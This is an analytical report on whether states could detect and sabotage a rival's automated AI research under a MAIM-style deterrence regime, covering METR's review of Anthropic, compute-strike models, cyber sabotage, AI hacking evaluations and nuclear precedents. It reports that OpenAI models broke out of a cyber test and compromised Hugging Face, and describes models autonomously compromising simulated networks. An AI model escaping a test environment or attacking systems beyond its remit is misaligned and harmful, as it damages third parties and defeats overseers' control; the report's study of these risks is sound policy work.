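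The trigger could be the speed of progress instead of the share of work. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses it when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of the company, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

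That investigation ran for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A government that had set its threshold at a doubling could have concluded from this range that Anthropic was well below the threshold or far above it.

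Insiders were also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with the internal data, the company and its reviewers could not settle whether the models had crossed it.

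People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same productivity figures. Anthropic estimated in the spring that overall progress would double only if AI raised its staff's productivity about ten times more than the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guessed that progress would double once researchers could work about five times faster, and thought that a fortyfold gain would do much more than double it. A Chinese analyst with a stolen copy of the productivity figures would have had to decide which estimate to believe before telling Beijing whether to worry.

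### What could a rival have learned without the disclosure?

Large AI projects are easy to find. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as a physical industrial installation, which a foreign government can monitor using satellites, electricity consumption and purchasing records. The government can compare what it sees with a company's hiring and publications. But the same cluster may serve customers, run permitted research and support military programmes.

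An analyst who counted only chips and megawatts could have missed the main change at Anthropic in 2026. Chan and Huamani report that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the work.

Released models would have given a better clue. A foreign government can test any model it can buy access to, so it could have noticed that Anthropic's products were improving faster. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. But as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and a company may use a model internally before selling it.

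| Source of information | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | Where the large data centres are and roughly how much compute they can support | Whether the chips serve customers or do research |
| Chip purchases | How fast a company is adding compute | How much its algorithms have improved |
| Released models | What the company could build by the release date | What it uses internally, and how much AI helped to build it |
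| Company disclosures | How far the company thinks automation has gone | Anything it leaves out or does not measure |
| Spies and stolen documents | Algorithms, plans and internal use of AI | How to interpret evidence that puzzles the company's own researchers |

Public disclosures can also mislead. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two in the public version, but accepted in the private version that it might be higher. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company has good commercial reasons to do this, but a worried foreign government would want to see that information.

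Espionage could fill some of the gap. Much of the data behind the 26 per cent figure was in work records and Slack messages, which a foreign service might steal. Barnett and Scher think a standoff stays stable only if rivals can see well into each other's projects. They think visibility is probably high while leading models need many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. Wildeford and Delaney mention that hidden data centres and methods that spread training across many sites might reduce visibility. Better security at the laboratories would also reduce it. Spies may therefore learn enough today to alarm a government, but probably not enough to tell it that a project has just become fully autonomous.

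### The trouble with demanding inspections

Abecassis argues that the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A threat to attack when a rival crosses a line is weak if nobody can see the crossing. Inspections are supposed to make it visible, but the threat is supposed to secure those inspections in the first place.

A state could threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. Abecassis regards this as a kind of blackmail that states have reason to resist, and advises great caution about information obtained that way. A narrower threat might apply only if the rival refused to admit inspectors to data centres above a certain size. A refusal would be easy to recognise, but the state would be threatening a country over data centres that might not be used for anything dangerous.

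The problem is also less circular than Abecassis suggests. A government can begin with partial evidence from spies, and companies sometimes open up for reasons unrelated to foreign threats. Anthropic, for example, invited METR in while preparing to list its shares and during an American debate about slowing AI down. So some transparency can come before any threat, though the redactions show how limited it may be. Hendrycks and Khoja say that transparency would let states enforce earlier and safer lines. That is plausible, but it also gives the target a reason to refuse transparency.

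Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem when looking for secret sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), national intelligence agencies voluntarily pass on tips from their spies and satellites, and the inspectors identify a suspect site and then investigate it. The same approach could help to find a hidden data centre. It would help less with a forbidden use of a known data centre, since the inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing. The tools for that are immature, and nacicankaya's blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* described the development of technical demonstrations and a research community in this field as still in its infancy.

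Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better tools would be enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Underground tests most needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

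Daley draws three lessons from this history for an agreement to declare large training runs. First, inspectors cannot easily check compliance without learning secrets. Someone who examines a data centre's chips, network and workload might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. Missile silos are easier to inspect because they can be counted from a distance, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to go inside to find out which. AI data centres fall between the two. Under MAIM, the country sending the inspectors has also announced that it may sabotage the site. A list of bottlenecks would help a saboteur, so the host would have even more reason to keep inspectors out.

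The second lesson is that better monitoring can also be better spying. AI analysis could extract a laboratory's research schedule from seemingly harmless records, and a government has to worry about what future systems might extract from data it hands over now. If it restricts the data, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more. The third is that politicians decide how much doubt to tolerate. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and the science did not determine how much of that risk a government should accept.

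Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative" and that the best available aim is to detect important cheating early enough to respond. Discovering a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives no useful warning. Daley also expects this kind of monitoring to appeal mainly to countries that do not believe a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. If one side thinks it can win outright, it has little reason to give its rival any warning. MAIM is meant for that situation, so it would have to use threats to get access that the leader would not grant willingly.

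### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis proposes moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. A foreign government can see a chip factory or a huge data centre being built, and would have years to respond instead of weeks or months. It would also not need to judge how much of a company's research had been automated.

Such a line would block much harmless activity too. The chips that could run a recursion also run medical research and office software, and Abecassis accepts that other benefits of advanced AI would arrive later. Hendrycks and colleagues placed their line so close to the danger because they want to keep those benefits.

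A limit on compute would also need regular revision. Daley thinks monitoring large training runs is defensible for now, because they need chips, power and coordination and leave evidence before the model is complete. But better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute, and some models become more capable without new training by using more compute to answer a question. This concern is pressing because METR found that compute growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A cap on total compute would still restrict how many AI researchers a company could run at once, so it would have some value even if a cap on training runs became obsolete.

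An earlier line would have been easiest to set before the data centres existed. Many are now running, and a limit below today's level would mean forcing a rival to dismantle some of them. A government could avoid that by setting a higher limit, but it would then have to accept that companies can keep automating research with the compute they already own.

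## Could sabotage stop an AI project, or only delay it?

Even a rival that noticed a recursion in time would need an attack that worked. The target country may be able to replace or work around what it loses, and its government may carry on with the project if it expects a delay of only a year.

### A model of strikes on compute

One researcher built a quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute to estimate how long physical attacks on data centres and chip factories would postpone superintelligence if the victim kept racing. The estimated delay was roughly one to five years, and it never exceeded three years in scenarios where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Delaney mentored the work, and Khoja and Abecassis, who disagree about MAIM, both gave feedback.

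The calculation starts with the amount of "effective compute" a developer would need to reach superintelligence or an earlier milestone. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. The milestones and the formula for how compute speeds up algorithmic progress come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The growth of the world's compute comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean. Each country's share, and how it is spread across sites, comes from Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware and models. The researcher then subtracted some of a country's compute and calculated how much later it would reach each milestone.

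Data on Chinese compute are sparse. The researcher started from an estimate that China had about 14 per cent of the world total, then lowered this to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States would partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. Later figures suggest that this was reasonable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 per cent of global compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States.

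The minimal scenarios cover two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker destroys between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's existing compute by hitting its largest data centres, perhaps a few dozen sites. This barely changes the date of superintelligence, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's. In the second, the attacker leaves the data centres alone and destroys the factories that make and package advanced chips, of which there are fewer than a dozen. This would probably cut the production of new compute by more than 90 per cent for years. The longest delay from attacking the factories is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centres.

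Attacking chip factories works best early, while most of the chips a project will need have not yet been made. By the time powerful AI systems provide clear evidence of danger, the project may already have enough chips. A government would therefore have to strike when it had the least evidence to justify it.

The medium scenario combines the two attacks, so the country loses both its existing chips and its factories. The longest delay does not grow much, but the attack stays effective for longer, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on its factories. In the maximal scenario, the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of the new compute that comes online each month, for as long as the campaign lasts. This causes by far the most damage to research, but it would mean bombing another country indefinitely.

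Additional compute has diminishing returns. For illustration, if research speed rose with the square root of compute, destroying half a country's chips would slow its research by only 29 per cent, while destroying 99 per cent would slow it by 90 per cent. An attacker therefore gains most from destroying the last few sites, which are likely to be the hardest to find and hit.

### Why losses wash out

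A single attack on data centres achieves little because computing capacity is growing so quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock of existing chips, which an attacker would be destroying, has grown at almost the same rate. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year, which also means doubling about every nine months.

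Suppose a country's stock of compute doubles every nine months, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the factories intact. If the stock before the attack is 1, the country would normally have added 2^(*t*/9) − 1 after *t* months. Because the factories are intact, it still adds that much to the surviving 0.1. The stock returns to its old level when 0.1 + 2^(*t*/9) − 1 = 1, which gives *t* = 9 × log₂(1.9), or about 8 months.

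Now suppose the attack also destroys the supply of new chips, and the surviving tenth has to regrow at the old rate. The stock recovers when 0.1 × 2^(*t*/9) = 1, so *t* = 9 × log₂(10), or about 30 months.

The difference becomes even larger if the project needs more compute than it had on the day of the attack:

| Compute needed, relative to the stock before the attack | Months to reach it with no attack | Months if factories survive | Months if supply is also destroyed |
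|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Twice as much | 9 | 14 | 39 |
| Four times as much | 18 | 21 | 48 |
| Eight times as much | 27 | 28 | 57 |

Sabotage would delay a project that needs eight times as much compute by only about one month if the factories survive. If the sabotage also destroys supply, the delay would be 30 months however much compute the project needs. Continuing to destroy 90 per cent of all new chips while the factories kept running would also cause a 30-month delay, because the country would always have a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had.

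These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts. They apply worldwide growth rates to a single country, and they measure only the time needed to rebuild the chip stock, whereas the strike model also accounts for better algorithms. The second case is especially artificial because the stock would hardly grow at first if nobody could make advanced chips for several years, and a country with access to foreign factories might recover faster than calculated.

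Still, the arithmetic shows that an attacker has to destroy what exists and then prevent its replacement. Some ways to slow replacement are less violent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that a hostile state could attack supply chains or use information operations to inflame local anger at data centres and at the power and water projects that serve them. A cancelled construction permit might delay a data centre for as long as a bomb would, and few governments would go to war over a permit. But such campaigns work too slowly to help against a project months from completion.

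### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

A country that has lost most of its compute can also devote a larger share of what remains to AI research. Normally, several competing companies own the chips and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the chips and give them to its leading laboratory. The strike model assumes that the laboratory would get nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of any built afterwards, and would use its whole share for AI research.

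Under that assumption, the government almost cancels out the medium attack if it centralises compute in the same month. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading laboratory may end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The attacker would have pushed its rival into the national AI programme it feared.

For example, the leading laboratory might have a quarter of the country's compute before an attack destroys 70 per cent of the total. If the laboratory then gets nine-tenths of what remains, it has 27 per cent of the original stock, slightly more than before, and it no longer has to share its chips with paying customers. If the attack destroys 90 per cent, the same share gives the laboratory only 9 per cent of the original stock, and it is clearly worse off, at least until new chips arrive.

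Centralising would deprive hospitals, banks and software companies of services they rely on, in the middle of a national emergency. The laboratory would also need time to make its software run on other companies' chips. A government that believed its survival was at stake might accept the disruption and delay, but the model's assumption that it could centralise within a month favours the defender.

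### What the strike model leaves out

The model also assumes that the defending government would pay whatever it took to keep building. Private investors and insurers might not want to replace billion-dollar buildings that a foreign power had just destroyed. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected America's largest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of the country's GDP. A government that treated AI as a matter of survival could probably find that much money, but a year of hesitation or legislative delay would set the project back far longer than the model implies.

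Other simplifications favour the attacker. The charts show what would happen if a given percentage of a country's compute disappeared, but they don't account for how many weapons would get past its air defences. A single site may also contain several data halls, which the attacker would have to destroy separately.

The most uncertain input is how fast AI would improve its own algorithms. The researcher concludes that no state could hold off superintelligence indefinitely by striking compute if an intelligence explosion (another term for a runaway recursion) makes algorithms more efficient quickly enough. If that feedback were weak, projects would depend more on the number of chips, and strikes would delay them longer. But weak feedback would also make a sudden, overwhelming lead less likely and give governments less reason to strike, so MAIM is most needed in the conditions where strikes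 on compute work worst.

The one-to-five-year range covers only attacks on compute. It leaves open whether cyberattacks, economic pressure or the loss of key staff could achieve more, alone or combined with strikes.

### Can an attacker reach enough of the targets?

A delay of several years would require an attacker to destroy several dozen data centres and factories. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets and argues that neither the United States nor China could hit them all on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The two counts may be compatible, since several dozen sites could easily contain hundreds of separate buildings and power connections.

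The concentration of computing capacity in large data centres makes sabotage easier. According to Epoch AI, the record for capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's total has grown more slowly, so the largest site holds a rising share of it. At those rates, the record would grow eightfold in 21 months while the total grew about fivefold. But different companies have held the record at different times, so an attacker could badly damage one laboratory by destroying its main site and still leave several others for the government to take over.

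China would find a physical strike much harder than the United States would. It would need to hit more targets, with armed forces less able to fight far from home, and the strike model's author considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible. A strike would also damage China's own chip supply, because its developers rely heavily on imported and smuggled chips. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Stewart (2026) mentions research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain. This is a problem for MAIM because China is the rival most likely to fear American superintelligence, yet it is poorly placed to stop the project with physical strikes.

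An American attacker would have fewer Chinese sites to hit, and might have even fewer in future. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can nearly match its American competitors, and that Beijing will conceal its strengths and weaknesses. The United States would then have a few very valuable targets but be less certain which of them mattered.

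Either country could make itself harder to attack. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, hardening it, defending it actively, and keeping spare capacity. Spare capacity helps against hackers as well as missiles, unlike a bunker, because the operator can move its work there whatever caused the damage. But it is expensive for a company in a race, which would rather use every chip.

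Spreading a single large training run across distant sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and sit idle when the connections are slow. Better methods could reduce this delay. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the possibility that distributed training and more efficient algorithms will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary.

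Automated research may be easier to disperse than training. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers doesn't need them all in one building, since each copy can run on a small group of chips and share its findings over an ordinary network connection. Many experiments are also much smaller than a full training run. If research can be dispersed this way, the activity that MAIM is mainly meant to stop could continue at surviving sites after an attack destroyed the largest data centre, though more slowly.

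### Corrupting the work instead of the hardware

Milder forms of sabotage avoid most of these military problems, since a spy or hacker might need access to only one laboratory. But the damage is often easier to undo.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They also track its performance closely, so they would probably notice serious interference well before training finished. MIRI's David Abecassis points out that they could then go back to the last good checkpoint, even if they had not spotted the damage immediately. If saboteurs corrupted a run three weeks before anyone noticed, the developers would lose those three weeks and the time spent finding the cause.

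A saboteur could make smaller changes that are harder to detect, but these would usually do less harm. The worst case for the developers would be a subtle flaw that they discovered only after building several later models on top of it. They could also lose confidence in their results and start checking everything twice. Either might delay the project by months, though the saboteur would have little control over the length of the delay.

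Checkpoints help only if the attacker cannot reach them. *Red Kraken*, an account of a CSIS exercise, recommends backups that nobody can alter and regular tests of whether an operator can return to an earlier model. The exercise was about military transport, but the advice applies equally to an AI laboratory. A company that has never practised restoring a large model may find out during an attack that its backups are incomplete.

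Cyberattacks also tend to lose their value once used. Many depend on a software flaw that the victim doesn't know about, and the victim can fix the flaw once an attack reveals it. After a few serious incidents, companies would probably also disconnect their most sensitive computers from the internet, limit what each employee could see, and vet staff more strictly, which would make later attacks harder.

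Fixing a flaw takes time, however. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which an open-weight AI model, one whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied fixes that had not yet reached users. A flaw can therefore remain useful to attackers for a while after its discovery, especially against an organisation that is slow to update its software.

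Insiders can get around many of these defences. An engineer with legitimate access does not need to break into a disconnected network, and can judge which changes colleagues are least likely to question. But a government has to recruit that person in advance, inside the right company and preferably the right team. Each time an employer discovers an insider, it becomes more suspicious of its other staff. If a laboratory then restricts access, it will work more slowly, so even a failed attack may cause some delay.

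Destroying equipment through software would do more lasting harm than corrupting data, but it would be hard to damage enough of the equipment. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A national AI effort uses different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, so an attack designed for one may not work on another. Operators who noticed the damage could also turn off the power before it spread. Abecassis expects such an attack to slow a project but not stop it.

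Abecassis has seen the same result in tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders of governments and AI companies. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

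Abecassis admits that the sample is small. The organisers of such a game also decide how much damage each attack does, so the outcome partly reflects what they already believed. The exercises are better evidence about the players, who treated sabotage as a normal part of competition and kept racing despite it.

### What AI hackers changed in 2026

Abecassis wrote in April 2025, before AI systems could carry out long cyberattacks by themselves. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tests this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

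That was in April 2026. On 1 December, the institute announced a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range. It has better security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

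The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with cyberattacks. Those safeguards matter a great deal for criminals who rent the model from OpenAI, but much less for a state, which could use its own model or a stolen one.

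Real systems remain harder for AI models to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, includes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those rated Hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. Attacking a well-protected AI laboratory might be closer in difficulty to the Elite challenges than to attacking a typical company. However, CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts that OpenAI models broke out of a cyber test in July 2026 and compromised a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a popular online platform for sharing AI models.

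The exercise in *Red Kraken* took place the same month and shows how an AI attacker might choose its targets. Members of two congressional committees played the United States in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It first attacked West Coast ports, causing disruptions of roughly three to five days. When the American players strengthened some defences, it attacked whatever they had left exposed, and finally the data and software that planners used to schedule cargo.

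A short disruption was valuable to Beijing in that scenario because a few days can decide whether troops arrive in time. It would be far less useful against an AI project that had months left to run. The agent's last move is more relevant to a laboratory, because its targets included training data, the permissions given to automated systems, and the people who approve those systems' actions. A company that hands its research to thousands of AI agents depends on all of these, and a saboteur who interfered with them could waste a lot of work before anyone noticed.

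AI could also make attackers less likely to run out of software flaws to exploit. If an AI system can find a new flaw in a few hours at very little cost, losing one to a software fix matters less. An attacker could strike again each time the victim recovered, much as the attacker destroys each new data centre in the maximal strike scenario. Repeated attacks of this kind are probably the most promising way for sabotage to cause a long delay without missiles.

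But a laboratory can use the same technology to defend itself, by having an AI system attack its network, fixing the weaknesses found and repeating the exercise after every change. It can give that system its source code and network plans, which an outsider would first have to steal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Organisations that do this quickly may become harder to attack than they were before AI hackers existed, while slower ones are in more danger.

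It is unclear which side gains more overall, but the project that MAIM is meant to restrain would have an advantage. It would be a leading laboratory that probably had a better model than its rivals and could use it to strengthen its own defences before anyone outside had access. A rival would usually attack with a weaker model, unless it had already stolen the laboratory's best one.

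## What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes and data centres?

Estimates of how long sabotage would delay an AI project come mostly from models and war games, because no state has openly attacked one to slow it down. But states have attacked nuclear programmes, and in 2026 Iran hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. The nuclear attacks resemble MAIM in purpose, since the attackers wanted to stop a rival from acquiring something dangerous, while Iran's strikes resemble it only in the choice of target.

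| Programme | What the attacker hit | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | Nothing, as the United States held back | None | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | The unfinished Osirak reactor | Disputed | Started a secret weapons programme |
| Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | About 1,000 centrifuges | From very little to two years | Replaced them and expanded |
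| Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor at al-Kibar | Apparently permanent | Denied everything and cleared the site |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Three enrichment plants, other sites and leading scientists | From a few months to "many years" | Kept its uranium and shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

These cases are better evidence about the damage attacks do than about whether threats deter. Attacks leave a record, but they usually mean that earlier threats failed or that nobody made any. If a government quietly drops a weapons programme because it fears an air raid, historians may never find out.

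### The raid on China that never happened

In the early 1960s the United States could have destroyed China's nuclear sites, and China had no means of striking American territory in return. The National Security Archive (2001), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, describes how President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the sites or sending covert paramilitary teams. American officials also discussed a preventive attack with senior Taiwanese officials. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his diary that a White House meeting in June 1963 touched on an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (National Security Archive, 2014) notes that the official published record leaves out that passage.

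Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered a strike on China's nuclear programme. That summer he sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test-ban treaty and told him to raise the programme with the Soviets. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, read this as an attempt to explore joint political action and, if necessary, joint military action. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, thinks Kennedy had no specific plan and was not really pressing for a strike.

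The discussion continued under Lyndon Johnson. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included American nuclear weapons. American officials asked the Soviet Union about working together, but the Soviets weren't interested. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the following month.

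The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives much of the credit for this restraint to a study from October 1963. The study argued that a Chinese bomb would change little, because the United States would remain so much stronger that it could still respond to Chinese aggression in Asia as before. This seems too generous, since officials were still discussing a strike almost a year later. But the study's argument matters for MAIM, because leaders could accept a Chinese bomb if they believed it would not be decisive, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues say superintelligence might be. A government that agreed with them would find it harder to refrain from attacking than Johnson's did.

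According to the National Security Archive, the same study also recognised that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. If Beijing had known of talk of a preventive strike, it would have had one more reason to build the bomb quickly. Washington never publicly threatened a strike, so the case doesn't show whether a clear warning would have stopped China.

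### Iraq and Syria

Israel's campaign against Iraq's Osirak reactor moved up something like MAIM's escalation ladder. In 1979 an explosion damaged reactor parts awaiting shipment to Iraq in a French warehouse. In 1980 an Egyptian nuclear scientist working for Iraq was murdered in a Paris hotel. Most accounts blame Israeli intelligence for both. France delivered the reactor anyway, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it before its operators loaded any fuel.

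Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Defenders of the raid argue that it closed off Iraq's quickest route to plutonium and that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli commander who planned the raid for making his own job easier.

Several scholars doubt that the raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005) argues that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium for weapons, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme.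 Ten years later, despite the programme's inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the evidence better than the claim that the raid simply succeeded, though nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. It also suggests that the raid made Iraq's programme harder to monitor, a drawback that calculations of delay leave out. Before 1981, foreigners could see Iraq's most worrying nuclear facility and worked inside it. Afterwards, Iraq enriched uranium at sites that Western intelligence agencies largely missed until the Gulf War. An AI company that lost a well-known data centre might likewise resume its research somewhere less conspicuous.

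Israel's strike on Syria is the clearest success. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel gave no public warning and did not admit the raid until 2018. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up another building in its place. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

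Nobody has shown that Syria built another reactor after Israel's 2007 raid. Syria had relied on foreign designers for a single facility that it could not easily replace, and civil war broke out four years later. The United States and China each have thousands of AI researchers and many data centres, so they could start again much more easily. Because Israel kept silent about the raid, it denied Syria a reactor without trying to deter anyone, although other governments could still draw conclusions from it.

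### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Neither government had warned Iran that it would sabotage the machines in this way. The worm hid its effects from the plant's operators, so they had reason to suspect faulty equipment.

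The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012 David Sanger reported in the New York Times that Obama administration officials put the delay to the programme at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found little evidence that the effect was so large. Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing during the attack, and Barzashka argued that the worm's discovery made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities.

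The two sides measured Iran's progress against different baselines. Output can rise while a programme still falls behind where it would otherwise have been, and nobody could observe how many centrifuges Iran would have been running without Stuxnet. But the growth in output shows that the worm did not stop Iran. An AI company would also have a growing stock of equipment, so a modest delay would be equally hard to detect from outside, and a saboteur might not know whether the attack had worked.

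Iran gave up far more under the 2015 nuclear agreement than it lost to Stuxnet. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, and accepted close inspection. Sanctions did much to bring Iran into negotiations, and sabotage and the fear of an Israeli air raid may have helped. If they did, that would support Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that pressure can lead to inspections. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

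### The bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. On 13 June Israel began a bombing campaign that killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists and hit Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel had no weapon that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant deep underground. Eight days into the campaign, the United States bombed all three sites.

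Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, collected conflicting estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's early estimate was "maybe a few months". The Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". Politics explains part of the gap, since President Trump had already announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The officials were also measuring different things. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said rebuilding all three sites would take years, but Iran might not need all three to make a bomb.

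Another measure is how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that, before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies had estimated three to six months. After the strikes, they estimated nine months to a year. By these estimates, the largest attack on a nuclear programme in decades added about six months to the time Iran would need.

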